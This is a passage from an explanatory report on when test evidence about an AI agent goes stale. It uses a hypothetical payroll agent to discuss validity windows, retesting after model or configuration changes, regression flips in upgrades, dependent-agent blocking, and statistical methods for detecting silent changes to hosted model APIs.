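They conclude that each result should have a validity window whose length depends on the kind of evidence. Labels from crowd workers might be valid for weeks, a controlled study for months, and a formal proof indefinitely. Once the window ends, the result's reliability drops to a minimum that means "uncertain, not disproved". This status makes sense for the January result, which gives no reason to think that the agent now files badly.

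The window lengths are harder to defend. A window's length should depend on how fast the subject of the evidence changes, not on how strong the evidence is. Crowd labels may be less trustworthy than a controlled study, but that does not make them go out of date sooner. A careful study of a model behind an alias can become irrelevant the next day if the provider points the alias to a different model, and a proof about a program applies only until the program changes. Gilda and Gilda leave the effect of validity windows to future empirical work.

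Their paper on engineering decisions gives the rule as a formula. If evidence e has reliability R(e) on a scale from 0 to 1, its effective reliability at time t is

R_eff(e, t) = R(e) if t ≤ valid_until(e), and 0.1 otherwise.

Expiry also changes the scores of bad results. If a test scored an idea at 0.05, the score rises to 0.1 when the result expires, meaning that nobody knows any more whether the idea fails. When evidence expires, the team must gather it again, waive the expiry with a written reason, or retire the decision that relied on it.

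The same paper comes closest to providing data on expired evidence. Gilda and Gilda reviewed 62 past software architecture decisions from two of their own projects and applied validity windows averaging 53 days. Fourteen decisions (23 per cent) had expired evidence. The teams had discovered 12 of these during incidents or while reworking code, and the audit found the other two. Understanding a decision with expired evidence took 4.2 hours on average.

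The 23 per cent figure is a poor measure of how often evidence fails, because a decision counted as stale once its date had passed, even if it was still correct. Halving the windows would have made more decisions stale without any change in the software. Gilda and Gilda acknowledge this, and that they have no independent record of when the decisions became invalid. The 12 discoveries are somewhat better evidence that outdated reasons cause trouble. But the researchers assigned the windows afterwards, to their own projects, and there is no count of decisions that caused trouble while their evidence was still in date.

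### Age and the currency of a claim

The main objection to such windows is that, in Iacono's words, "Age is not an effect size". The number of days since a test does not determine how much the result has changed, if at all. A new model may barely change the score on a task that the old one had nearly mastered, but make another task feasible for the first time. Iacono cites OpenAI's own comparisons of GPT-5.5 with its successor, GPT-5.6, which show gains ranging from 5.8 points on one benchmark to 15.1 on another. These gains came from a single update within one family of models, and may also reflect differences in prompts and tools.

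The objection accompanies an audit of 40 studies that tested generative AI models and appeared between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026. For each one, Iacono took the newest model it named and counted the days from that model's release to the study's appearance:

| Finding | Studies or days |
|---|---|
| Median age of the newest model | 281 days |
| Middle half of the studies | 75 to 478 days |
| Full range | 11 to 939 days |
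| Median for 25 journal articles | 395 days |
| Median for 14 preprints | 56 days |
| Tested at least one model family that already had a successor | 35 of 40 |
| Gave an exact model version | 7 of 40 |
| Clearly repeated some tests on a successor | 3 of 40 |

The fortieth record is a laboratory report whose newest model was 49 days old. Another study added a newer model at a late stage but did not present it as an update.

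These numbers measure how old models are when results about them appear. They do not show how many of the results had stopped being true, because Iacono reran none of the tests. He chose the studies for variety rather than at random, coded them alone, and warns that the counts cannot be generalized to the whole field. All 40 studies included an OpenAI system. The best-supported conclusion is that a document's recent date is a poor sign that its evidence is recent. In three preprints posted on 15 July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

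Iacono proposes judging conclusions by claim currency instead of age. Claim currency is the extent to which a conclusion still has adequate support after changes in models, tools and surrounding systems. It can differ between two conclusions from the same test. "The agent passes 98 per cent of our payroll cases" depends on the exact configuration and could fail at the next model update. "Our accountants find errors faster when the agent lists its sources" is partly about accountants and would probably remain true through several changes of model. The firm should therefore set an expiry date for each claim it relies on rather than for the whole test report. Iacono offers his classification as an aid to reporting and has not tested whether it predicts which conclusions fail.

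He still suggests a review date fixed in advance as one reason to repeat a test, and he sets one for his own paper, 17 July 2027, unless new evidence calls for a review sooner. His objection is enough to reject any rule that takes a few points off a score for each month that passes, but not a rule that requires a review after a set time, provided that the findings determine what happens to the validation.

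### Gradual decay and sudden failure

Some proposals discount evidence of competence as it ages. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, a 2026 proposal for tying an AI agent's economic permissions to its certified robustness, multiplies the robustness score by exp(−λΔt), where Δt is the time since certification and λ is a decay rate. The paper's justification for the formula is that decay starts slowly and then accelerates, but an exponential curve falls fastest at the start and then slows. With λ at 1.5 per year, an agent loses about 12 per cent of its original score in the first 30 days and about 6 per cent of its original score in the 30 days after day 180.

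*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) uses the same curve for a different quantity, an organisation's confidence that the evidence warrants a decision, such as keeping an agent in use. This confidence can fall while the system works exactly as before, because it is a property of the evidence. The organisation sets a threshold in advance, higher for decisions that could do more harm, and recertifies the system when confidence falls below it. Srivastava and Sah suggest, as an illustration and not a measurement, that a simple classifier in a stable setting might stay above its threshold for years and an agent in a shifting market only for weeks.

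In a footnote, they add that the smooth curve is a simplification, because real decay is often discontinuous. If the tax authority introduces a new withholding table on 1 June, the payroll agent, with the old figures in its instructions, is as good on 31 May as it was in January, but gets every affected filing wrong from 1 June. A formula that marked the agent down a little each day would understate its quality in May and overstate it in June.

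The curve can be read as the firm's confidence that its agent has not changed. If 1,000 firms have identical agents, each exposed to sudden changes at unpredictable times, every agent stays good until its first change, but the share of agents still unchanged falls smoothly. A firm that has not checked its agent since January cannot tell whether a change has occurred, so its confidence that none has should fall along the same curve. At λ = 1.5, that confidence is 46 per cent after 189 days. Multiplying the January score by it would give a "current score" of 45 per cent, which may not be the pass rate of either an unchanged agent or a badly broken one.

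Srivastava and Sah conclude that the interval between certifications should follow an estimated rate of decay, "not calendar convention". They give no estimate for any system.

### Calculating a validity window

The window follows from two numbers. The first is r, the average number of relevant changes per year, meaning changes that would make the January result an unreliable guide to some filings. The second is the tolerance p, the largest chance the firm will accept that such a change has happened without its knowledge.

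Assume that changes arrive independently of each other and at a constant average rate. Divide a period of t years into n short steps, so that the chance of a change in each step is about rt/n. The chance of getting through all n steps without one is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, and as the steps become shorter this approaches

P(no change in t years) = exp(−rt).

The firm wants this to be at least 1 − p, so the longest acceptable window is

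t = −ln(1 − p) / r.

With r = 1.5 and a tolerance of 10 per cent, t is 0.105/1.5 = 0.070 years, or about 26 days. It has been 189 days since the payroll agent's January result, so the chance that nothing relevant has changed is 46 per cent. On these assumptions, the firm should not rely on that result alone.

The value of 1.5, three changes in two years, is an assumption for the sake of the example. The window is inversely proportional to it, so an error in r carries over in full:

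| Relevant changes per year | Window at 5% tolerance | Window at 10% | Window at 25% | Chance of no change in 189 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 days | 77 days | 210 days | 77% |
| 1.5 | 12 days | 26 days | 70 days | 46% |
| 3 | 6 days | 13 days | 35 days | 21% |
| 6 | 3 days | 6 days | 18 days | 4% |

A firm could estimate r from its own history, but the counts will be small. If it found three relevant changes in the past two years, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.3 to 4.4 a year. At a tolerance of 10 per cent, the window could then be anywhere from 9 to 124 days. Measured rates of change for the model service would narrow the range for that part of the configuration, but not for the tax rules or the firm's own tools.

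The firm has more control over which changes count towards r. Changes it would hear about in time can have their own trigger, so the window needs to cover only the rest. If the firm would learn of two out of three changes from notices and bulletins, the rate of unnoticed changes falls from 1.5 to 0.5 a year, and the window grows from 26 days to 77. Reading notices may well be cheaper than running 300 test cases three times as often.

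Constant rates fit some changes badly. Tax rules often change on dates that the legislature sets well in advance, and for these a calendar entry is better than a probability. The payroll record's expiry date of 31 December works this way, and it is a reasonable limit on the answer key, which follows the rules for 2026. However, that date is 353 days after the test, and at r = 1.5 the chance of no relevant change by then is only 23 per cent, so it is much too late to protect against changes nobody notices.

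How the firm applies the window also depends on how often the agent works. Retesting every 26 days would mean 14 rounds a year, or 4,200 test cases, for an agent that may file only twice. The firm can run fewer tests by letting the validation lapse and checking its date when a request arrives, as long as there is time to retest before the filing is due. An agent that files every day needs scheduled retests. If its owner tests it every 26 days, the chance that an unseen change has occurred rises from zero to 10 per cent over each cycle and averages about 5 per cent.

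### The rules for pilots

US aviation rules set separate time limits for recent practice and for assessment by another person. Under *Recent flight experience*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR, version of 6 August 2026), a pilot in command who carries other people must, with some exceptions, have made three takeoffs and three landings within the preceding 90 days. The pilot must have made them in an aircraft of the same category and class as the one to be flown, and of the same type if that aircraft requires a type rating. To carry people at night, the pilot must have made three of each at night.

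Pilots know this as the rule for carrying passengers, but since 2 December 2024 the text has said "persons". According to *New Rule Impacts Flight Instruction*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had newly defined "passenger" to exclude instructors and their trainees, and "persons" brings them back under the rule. An exception lets an instructor and a trainee fly together, with nobody else on board, so the trainee can regain currency. A lapsed pilot can also make the landings alone by day, and nobody has to judge how good the landings are.

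eCFR's *Flight review* normally requires a pilot to spend at least an hour in the air and an hour on the ground with an authorised instructor every 24 calendar months. The instructor covers the current flight rules and chosen manoeuvres, and certifies satisfactory completion in the pilot's logbook. Some other tests and programmes can replace this review. Instrument flying combines a requirement for recent practice with an assessment for pilots whose practice has lapsed. A pilot must have completed six instrument approaches and some other tasks within the preceding six calendar months. One who has fallen short of this for more than six months can regain currency only by passing a check with an examiner, an instructor or another authorised person.

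The FAA's *Removal of Expiration Date on a Flight Instructor Certificate* (2024) also separates the certificate from the right to use it. Instructors' certificates issued from 1 December 2024 no longer expire, but their holders must show recent experience every 24 calendar months to keep teaching. An instructor who lapses by up to three months can return through a refresher course, while a longer lapse requires a practical test. Some commenters objected that removing the expiration date changed little in practice, since a lapsed instructor still may not teach. The payroll record likewise separates the January result from its use in July.

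The practice rule transfers poorly to a model with fixed weights. Three landings help a pilot maintain a skill that fades, and the pilot can feel a bad one. Filing three payroll returns doesn't change the model's weights, and the agent may have no way to detect an error in a return. If the firm copied the 90-day rule, its agent could keep its status even if all three returns it filed each quarter were wrong. After a year, an alias may also point to a different model, whereas a returning pilot is the same person.

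The flight review is a better model for agents, because someone other than the pilot judges the performance and because it covers the current rules. An instructor can catch a pilot who is working from last year's regulations, which is the same kind of fault as an agent working from an old withholding table. The requirement to practise in the same type of aircraft also has a counterpart, since an agent's test results count only for the configuration and domain in which it was tested. But the 24-month interval for pilots doesn't show how often to re-test software that its owner may replace several times a year.

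### Automatic revocation and empty reruns

A firm can enforce a window in software by having the system withdraw the agent's validated status every N days unless new evidence arrives. The main advantage is that nobody has to remember to do it. Gilda and Gilda prefer automated alerts to review schedules because teams under pressure to deliver tend to postpone reviews. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aviation certification, argues that every governance document should list the events that end its validity, set an interval after which revalidation is due even if none of them occurs, and name who must start it. A document without these terms counts as valid indefinitely by default.

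Other papers give elapsed time a smaller role. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires every authorisation to have an expiry date but does not require a full rerun at each review. It treats calendar reviews, monitoring, scheduled challenges (independent retests of the controls and monitors) and reassessment after an event as separate processes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns outside audits of leading AI companies, suggests that certifications should downgrade automatically after material changes or carry a time limit. It notes that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger a new certification.

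A fixed N also creates a predictable gap, because a change that arrives the day after a test goes unchecked until the next one. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* therefore adds random spot audits between certifications, with immediate demotion for an agent that fails one. Adding audits to the scheduled tests can only shorten the delay, but replacing the scheduled tests with the same number of random ones would lengthen it. With a test every 26 days, the average wait between a change and the next test is 13 days. With a 1-in-26 chance of a test each day, the average number of tests is the same, but the average wait is about 26 days. Random timing is worth the longer wait when somebody could prepare for a known date, as a vendor could by switching to its best model just before each test.

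Deadlines also give teams a reason to rerun a benchmark only to renew its date, as Gilda and Gilda foresee. They answer that the type of evidence still limits how much a result can count, so rerunning a weak test gives only weak support. This limit does not help when a team reruns a strong test without checking that its answer key is still correct. The firm could rerun its 300 payroll cases on 19 July with the old answer key, get 294 passes again, and have a validation that is one day old on 20 July. The rerun would be evidence that the model and tools still behave as they did in January, but not that the expected answers are still correct.

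One remedy is to date each part of the evidence separately and let each test renew only what it examined. The rerun on 19 July would renew the date for the agent's behaviour on the old cases. The answer key would keep its old date until an accountant checked it against the current rules, and the mix of cases would keep its old date until someone compared the suite with the firm's current clients. The validation would lapse when the oldest of the three dates passed its limit.

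Repeated attempts can also produce an empty renewal, because an agent's results vary from run to run. Suppose the firm requires 294 passes, and the agent has become slightly worse and now reaches 294 in only 40 per cent of runs. A team that may try three times and keep the best result will renew the validation 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6³). The firm should therefore record every run since the last validation, including failed and abandoned ones, and set the number of attempts before the first one starts.

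## Announced changes to the agent, and how much to retest

When the firm knows that something has changed, it has to decide how much of the January evidence the change affects. The change may be a new model version, edited instructions, a new tool or data format, an added data source, wider permissions, or another agent whose output the payroll agent now reads. Providers announce some of these changes, and the firm makes others itself, often without anyone thinking of the payroll validation. For example, an administrator who widens a credential for a different project has no reason to look up the payroll record.

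### Comparing the running agent with the record

Software can look up whether the agent's configuration has changed. In January, it saves the configuration to a file and computes a hash of each part. When a request arrives in July, it hashes the running configuration and compares the results with the stored hashes before the agent starts. If any differ, it holds the request until somebody has assessed the change. Each part has its own hash because the firm needs to know which part changed to decide what to retest, and a single hash of the whole configuration would show only that something had changed.

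*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a system of this kind for financial institutions. Each agent has a manifest, a version-controlled file that lists its model version, its tools, the agents it depends on and a hash of its instructions. Software scans the manifests after every edit and on a fixed schedule. A separate register holds the approved instructions, and a mismatch at run time suspends the agent until someone reviews the edit.

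Their text calls for this comparison at every invocation, but their default settings require it only for the riskiest of three tiers. The middle tier gets a daily check and the lowest a weekly one. The tier depends on a score,

R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T,

where I is the possible harm (1 to 10), A is the degree of autonomy (1 to 5) and T is a weighted count of tools, capped at 20. The top tier starts at 28.5. The payroll agent would have an A of 4, because people see only the exceptions, and a T of 6.5, mostly from its filing tool. Even with the maximum score for harm, R is 26.6, which puts the agent in the middle tier. An edit to its instructions could then affect a full day of filings before the next check. Comparing two hashes takes a fraction of a second, so the firm has little reason to do it less than every time.

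The comparison produces some false alarms. A hash changes if somebody adds a space, and it changes daily if the instructions include today's date, so the firm should hash the text before the software inserts the date. A match covers only the parts that the firm recorded, and Hsu and colleagues warn that institutions with older systems may find it hard to list every tool an agent can use. They recommend close scrutiny of any agent whose owner cannot produce that list.

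### Void, partial retest or no effect

Hsu and colleagues want to distinguish three verdicts, which the firm can make more precise by asking which old results still count. If a change voids the validation, none of the 300 January results supports using the new configuration. If it calls for a partial retest, the firm keeps the results that the change could not have affected and replaces the rest. If it has no effect, all 300 still count.

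Hsu and colleagues list the changes that ordinarily void a Profile. The payroll examples are invented:

| Change | Example for the payroll agent |
|---|---|
| Expansion to a new operating domain | Filing for the shop across the border |
| A class of action with more serious consequences | Creating other agents |
| Removal of a critical control | No longer handing over returns with a large tax bill |
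| New access, for instance with a change of owner | A new owner's team connects the agent to clients' bank records |
| New links between agents that let one delegate to another | A scheduling agent can order the payroll agent to file |
| A model or harness change that can alter tested behaviour | The provider's new model |

Most of these can be recognised from the configuration and the stated scope, without running the agent. The entry on models is harder to apply, because any new model can alter tested behaviour and the firm can find out whether it has only by testing. Read strictly, the entry therefore voids a Profile at every model update. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a bank uses an agent to handle payment exceptions. When the vendor releases a new model version, the bank suspends the Profile until a retest. They don't say how large that retest must be, and they list the line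 between a full evaluation and a limited one among their open research questions.

A judgment that a change has "no effect" also needs a reason. Moving the archived logs to another folder cannot change a filing if the agent never reads them. Reordering the list of tools might change one, because the list is part of the model's input. A cautious rule would reserve "no effect" for changes that don't alter the model's input, what its tools do, or the limits on its actions.

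Wider permissions can void a validation even if the agent's answers stay the same. Suppose the payroll credential can now alter clients' bank details, which the record prohibits. The agent might still produce the same 300 returns, but it could not alter bank details in January, so the tests are no evidence of whether it would do so when able. The quickest remedy is to withdraw the permission, so that the configuration matches the record again, and to check what the agent did in the meantime. The firm can also reverse an edit to the instructions, but it cannot return to a model that the provider has retired.

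### A one-word edit, and a tool with a new meaning

Suppose the agent's instructions tell it to hand over a return if the hours or the pension data are missing. Changing "or" to "and" would tell it to hand over only when both are missing, so it might file a return without pension data. Correcting a misspelt "pension" in the same sentence would also change the instructions' hash, so comparing hashes doesn't show which edit matters.

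Narayanan and Nagaraj avoid this judgement by treating every edit to the instructions as a model change that requires full validation. Experiments by Zahran and colleagues give this caution some support, since even a different date switched some answers. But most of those switches cancelled out, so a full rerun after each spelling correction would mostly measure random variation. The firm can run fewer tests by collecting small edits and testing them together before release. If that test fails, it will have to separate the edits to find the cause. The change from "or" to "and" deserves its own test, because a reader can see that it affects every case with missing data.

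The meaning of a tool's output can change while the tool's name stays the same. Suppose the rates tool returns a field called "allowance", the amount an employee may earn free of tax. The vendor changes it from a yearly to a monthly amount and mentions this in its release notes. The agent still divides the figure by twelve, so it withholds too much tax.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, recommend treating the format of an agent's output as a fixed contract and replaying recorded cases after every model update. Their agents propose ways to recover from faults in industrial plants, and a separate program checks each proposal. They expect updates to break the output format more often than they worsen the agent's reasoning, and expect format errors to be easier to detect automatically, but they give no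 data on how often either problem occurs.

A firm can apply the same kind of format check to a tool, but the check would accept the new allowance because the field still contains a number. A query with a known answer would be more useful. If the tool returned 12,000 for a standard employee in January and returns 1,000 now, the firm has a reason to read the release notes before the agent files anything. It can then correct the instructions and rerun the cases that use the field.

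### Upgrades that raise the average and break some tasks

A new model can score higher than the old one and still fail cases that the old one passed. Suppose the withholding table had not changed and the payroll agent passes 297 of the 300 cases with its new model. It may now pass all six cases it failed in January but fail three pension cases it used to pass. Its pass rate would have risen from 98 to 99 per cent, while its failures on pension cases rose from 1 in 24 to 3 in 24.

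Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured losses of this kind in six upgrades of openly available models released between 2023 and 2025. They call each loss a negative flip and define the rate as

NFR = P(new model wrong | old model right).

The rate counts only the cases that the old model got right, so gains on other cases cannot hide the losses. Average accuracy rose in every upgrade, by between 4 and 29 percentage points. The losses on two sets of programming tasks were nevertheless substantial:

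| Benchmark | Tasks the old model solved, per upgrade | Of these, failed by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 43 to 125 | 10 to 17 |
| MBPP | 121 to 296 | 17 to 40 |

The new model failed at least 8 per cent of the HumanEval tasks that the old model had solved (10 of 125) and at least about 6 per cent of the MBPP tasks (17 of 296), assuming the fewest losses and the largest number of solved tasks. In one task, a program has to count the collisions between n cars driving one way and n cars driving towards them. The old model gave the correct formula, n × n, but the new model gave n(n − 1)/2.

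If the firm saves effort by retesting only the cases that the old model found difficult, it may miss others that the upgrade broke. Sheng and Lu tested a version of this approach by using the old model's confidence to predict which answers an upgrade would break. For each of their five main upgrades, they calculated the chance that the old model was less confident on a randomly chosen broken case than on a randomly chosen intact one, so a useless predictor would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, but from 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The firm should therefore include easy cases when it retests work that resembles programming more than multiple choice. The other signals in the study did not offer a general solution either, and its methods require access to model internals that providers of hosted models do not give.

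These results are a reason not to rely on averages, but they don't provide a failure rate to expect from an agent. The models in the main comparisons had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered isolated questions, once each and without tools. Since changing the date alone can switch some answers, part of the measured loss may come from borderline questions whose answers almost any change would switch. The firm can check for this by repeating each newly failed case several times with both models, if the old one is still available.

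If the new model really does handle pension cases worse, the firm could send only those cases to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried a more general version of this by sending the 10 per cent of requests with the highest predicted risk back to the old model. One of three examples they discuss produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The old model corrects some errors but brings back others that the new one had fixed.

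The firm must therefore compare results case by case, which requires January's log as well as its total. It can do this before the change if the provider announces the upgrade early enough and offers both versions for a time. The old model can then keep filing while the firm tests the new one.

### From a changed part to the test cases

A firm that retests only part of an agent needs a way to choose the test cases. Hsu and colleagues propose change-impact mapping for platforms on which staff build agents. The platform tracks how components depend on each other, so that an update invalidates only the Profiles that depend directly on the updated component. A firm can do the same within one agent by tracing a changed part to the abilities that use it, and then to the test cases for those abilities.

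Considered on its own, the ledger tool's new format may affect only some of the agent's abilities. Suppose the tool returns either a short salary summary or a detailed table of pay items, and the vendor has moved the gross and net pay columns in the table but left the summary unchanged. The agent uses the table to calculate hourly wages, divide pay when somebody joins or leaves during a month, deduct pension contributions and add tips, so the change puts its ability to do these tasks at risk.

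The firm then searches the January log for calls that returned the table. It finds them in 92 cases with hourly staff, 40 with starters and leavers, 24 with pension schemes and 4 with tips. The firm needs to rerun these 160 cases. The 140 cases with only salaried staff used the summary, so their results still count.

The rerun has to use the new format. If the test setup replays ledger data saved in January, the agent will receive the old table and pass as before. The rerun also needs cases that can reveal the likely error. An agent that confuses gross with net pay will still get the right answer for an employee whose gross and net pay are equal. The firm may need to write new cases, for example with an empty column or a very large deduction.

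This map assumes that the agent still uses its tools as it did in January. By July the agent has a new model, which may request the detailed table even for salaried staff, so the old log no longer justifies skipping the 140 cases. The log would have been enough to justify skipping them if only the format had changed. The firm should correct the expected answers for the new withholding table, then test all the groups with the new model and the new format together.

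Even when the map applies, it may be wrong. Someone may have overlooked a dependency, or a longer table may leave less room in the model's input for the instructions. The firm can check by rerunning a few supposedly unaffected cases. If one that passed reliably in January now fails repeatedly, the firm should widen the retest. How many cases to retest is a separate, statistical question.

### Adjusting the retest to the risk

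The depth of a retest can also depend on how much harm a failure could do. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, describe a framework for agents in drug development, created mainly by staff of AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA. It calculates a risk score,

R = A × M_reversibility × M_transparency × M_patient.

A runs from 1 for an agent that only retrieves text to 10 for one that changes its own decision logic. The multipliers increase the score if an action is hard to undo, if the reasons for it are hard to inspect or if it could harm patients. Outside medicine, another measure of harm can replace patient harm. The result determines how thoroughly to validate the agent, how much to document, how closely to monitor it and what should trigger re-validation.

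The payroll agent carries out approved actions by itself (A = 7). Its filings are hard to undo (1.5), its steps are easy to reconstruct (1.0), and a moderate multiplier of 1.25 can represent the harm from a wrong return. The product is 13.1, which is in the "high" range of 10 to 20.

In the framework's four examples, risk has little visible effect on which changes trigger re-validation. An agent that helps to choose trial sites has a risk score of 6.9 and needs re-validation after material changes, including those to its data sources, ranking rules, component versions, tool permissions or intended use. An agent that compares trial designs scores 30.4 and has a similar list of triggers, including changes to its models, tools, assumptions and intended use. The lists don't define "material", so the score is more useful for deciding how much evidence to gather once a change has triggered re-validation.

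Even for that purpose, the categories are unstable. Burugupalli and colleagues call their multipliers illustrative and show that a more compressed set moves three of the four examples down a category. With that set, the unchanged payroll agent would score 9.6 and become a "moderate" risk.

They also suggest an experiment that could test any scheme with three verdicts. Researchers would make controlled changes to an agent's model version, documents, permissions, coordination software or points of human control. Assessors would apply the framework before and after each change, without knowing which changes were expected to alter the risk. The results would show whether the framework creates unnecessary work by often reclassifying agents after trivial changes, and whether it misses risks from serious ones. Until someone runs this experiment, the verdicts rest on expert judgement.

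### The pending state and dependent agents

An agent awaiting a retest has neither passed nor failed in its new configuration, a state Narayanan and Nagaraj call Pending Revalidation. When their system detects a new model version, it suspends the agent and discards the baseline used to monitor its reasoning, because the old model produced that baseline. The agent resumes work only after passing its validation tests again, and the system allows no waivers in the top two tiers.

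An agent may also have to stop because another agent is faulty. Suppose the firm adds an intake agent that reads clients' emails and enters new employees in the ledger. The payroll agent's model, instructions and tools could all stay the same, but its input now comes from a system whose mistakes its tests didn't cover. Narayanan and Nagaraj represent such dependencies as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. If one agent fails validation, the rule blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly, even those that passed their own tests.

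One simulation applied the rule to 17 invented financial agents connected by 15 arrows. When an agent that executes trades was made to fail its test, the rule blocked the six agents downstream of it, including two that also received data directly from agents that had passed. The other ten kept their validated status.

The result follows from how the researchers defined blocking. They also prove that in any graph without loops, the rule blocks the failed agent's descendants and nothing else. The simulation ran no language model, and the researchers chose both the failure and the connections. It illustrates the rule and checks that the code follows it, but it is not field evidence and cannot show whether the six blocked agents would have made errors or whether the other ten were safe to use.

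The graph is only as accurate as the list of connections. If nobody declares that the payroll agent reads the intake agent's entries, a failure in the intake agent will not stop the payroll agent. The rule can also block too much, because it treats every arrow equally. If the intake agent fails, a bakery with no new employees may be unaffected, and a change-impact map could limit the block to returns that use the intake agent's entries.

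The blocking rule covers agents downstream of a failed or blocked agent, but not those downstream of a pending one. A firm that adopts it would have to decide whether the payroll agent may continue while the intake agent awaits its retest. Before lifting a block on the payroll agent, the firm should also run some payroll cases on the intake agent's new entries. The intake agent might pass its tests with a new model but start writing dates or job titles differently, and its pass would not show that the payroll agent can read them.

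## Unannounced changes and how to detect them

Comparing hashes reveals only changes to the firm's own configuration. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's responses, and nobody detected them for weeks. At their peak, they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and lists other changes a provider can make, such as serving a compressed version of a model or routing requests to a misconfigured server. In all of these cases, the model's name in the payroll agent's configuration could stay the same, and so the hash would too.

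In July the firm needs to know whether the provider still serves the model the firm tested in January, and whether the agent still does the work well. These need different kinds of measurement, because neither answer determines the other. Even with an unchanged model, the agent will file wrong returns if its instructions contain last winter's withholding figures. A changed model can also be better than the old one. And if an accountant finds 20 correct returns in June, the model may still be a new one that handles those 20 well but will fail on the first return involving a pension scheme.

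### Model equality testing

A single changed answer proves little, since answers vary from run to run. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore treat the comparison as a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of observations come from the same source. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the service answered prompt x with text y in January, and Q(y | x) the same probability in July. The hypothesis under test is that

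P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in a chosen set.

The firm cannot observe these probabilities, only samples of answers. In January, it sends each prompt several times and saves the answers, and it repeats this in July. A program then compares the answers to each prompt token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and counts the positions at which they agree. The measured distance between the January and July answers is large if answers from the same month resemble each other much more than they resemble answers from the other month. To judge whether the distance is larger than chance would produce, the program shuffles the January and July labels many times and recalculates the distance each time. It reports a difference if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original.

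Gao and colleagues tried this on five openly available models, altered by compressing the weights or adding a watermark to the output. They used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, with an average of 10 answers per prompt. The test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, meaning it typically detected an alteration in about three of four attempts. It was much weaker when the only difference was between 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. They also trained one of the models a little more on computer code, and the test detected this with the Wikipedia prompts, so the firm's prompts need not be about payroll.

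In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model), and 11 gave answers that differed from those produced with Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The audits compared each service with the original model and didn't track changes over time, so they don't show how often a service changes after a customer has tested it.

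Rerunning the firm's 300 payroll cases is the better way to check whether the work is still good, but a weak way to check whether the model is the same. As Gao and colleagues point out, a test that scores only correctness can miss a real difference between two models, because both may pass a case with differently worded answers.

Finding no difference is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the test compares answers only to the prompts that somebody sent. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that offer access to well-known models, used the test on three such services and warns against treating a pass as proof that the service is faithful.

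### Log-probability tracking

Before a model produces a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Some services return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities with the answer. These logarithms contain far more information than the answer, since a token's probability can fall from 67 to 60 per cent without visibly changing it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the logarithms to monitor services for changes very cheaply.

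Their program sends a prompt consisting of the single letter "x" once an hour and asks for one token in reply. It records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These fluctuate even when the model has not changed, because the provider processes each request together with other customers' requests and on different machines. The program therefore averages each token's log probability over 24 hourly replies and compares the result with the average over the 24 replies before those. If a token is missing from a reply, it gets the lowest value in that reply. The test statistic is the average absolute difference,

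S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|,

where ā_i and b̄_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later windows, and n is the number of tokens seen. Suppose three tokens average −0.4, −1.5 and −3.0 on Monday and −1.6, −0.5 and −4.4 on Tuesday. The differences are 1.2, 1.0 and 1.4, so S is 1.2.

The program raises an alarm if S is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The second condition prevents constant alarms from services whose values are naturally unstable. Because the two windows are adjacent, a sudden change raises S for about two days, until both windows contain only replies from the new model and S falls again. A firm that first looked at the chart in July would see nothing unusual if the change had happened in April, so the program has to store its alarms. A slow change could also go undetected, since each day would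 look much like the day before. Comparing July's replies directly with January's avoids both problems.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at 10 providers for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at 7 providers. They observed the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, so the rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks to 0.4 at xAI, and they found no suspected changes at OpenAI, whose 19 endpoints they observed for a combined 6.9 years. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models.

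The 37 changes are only suspected, because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. When the researchers asked about some earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the suspected changes was probably harmless, because the tokens' spelling changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial edit to the software that converts tokens to text.

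Even so, this is the nearest thing to a measured value for one part of r, the yearly rate of relevant changes that determines a validity window. At 0.86 changes a year, an endpoint has a 64 per cent chance of going 189 days without a change. At Fireworks's rate, that chance is only 32 per cent. If the firm accepts a 10 per cent chance of a change, the 0.86 rate gives a window of 45 days. Even with zero changes in 6.9 years, OpenAI's true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.43 a year. These rates also include changes that would not affect any payroll filings, and they leave out changes to the firm's tools or the tax rules.

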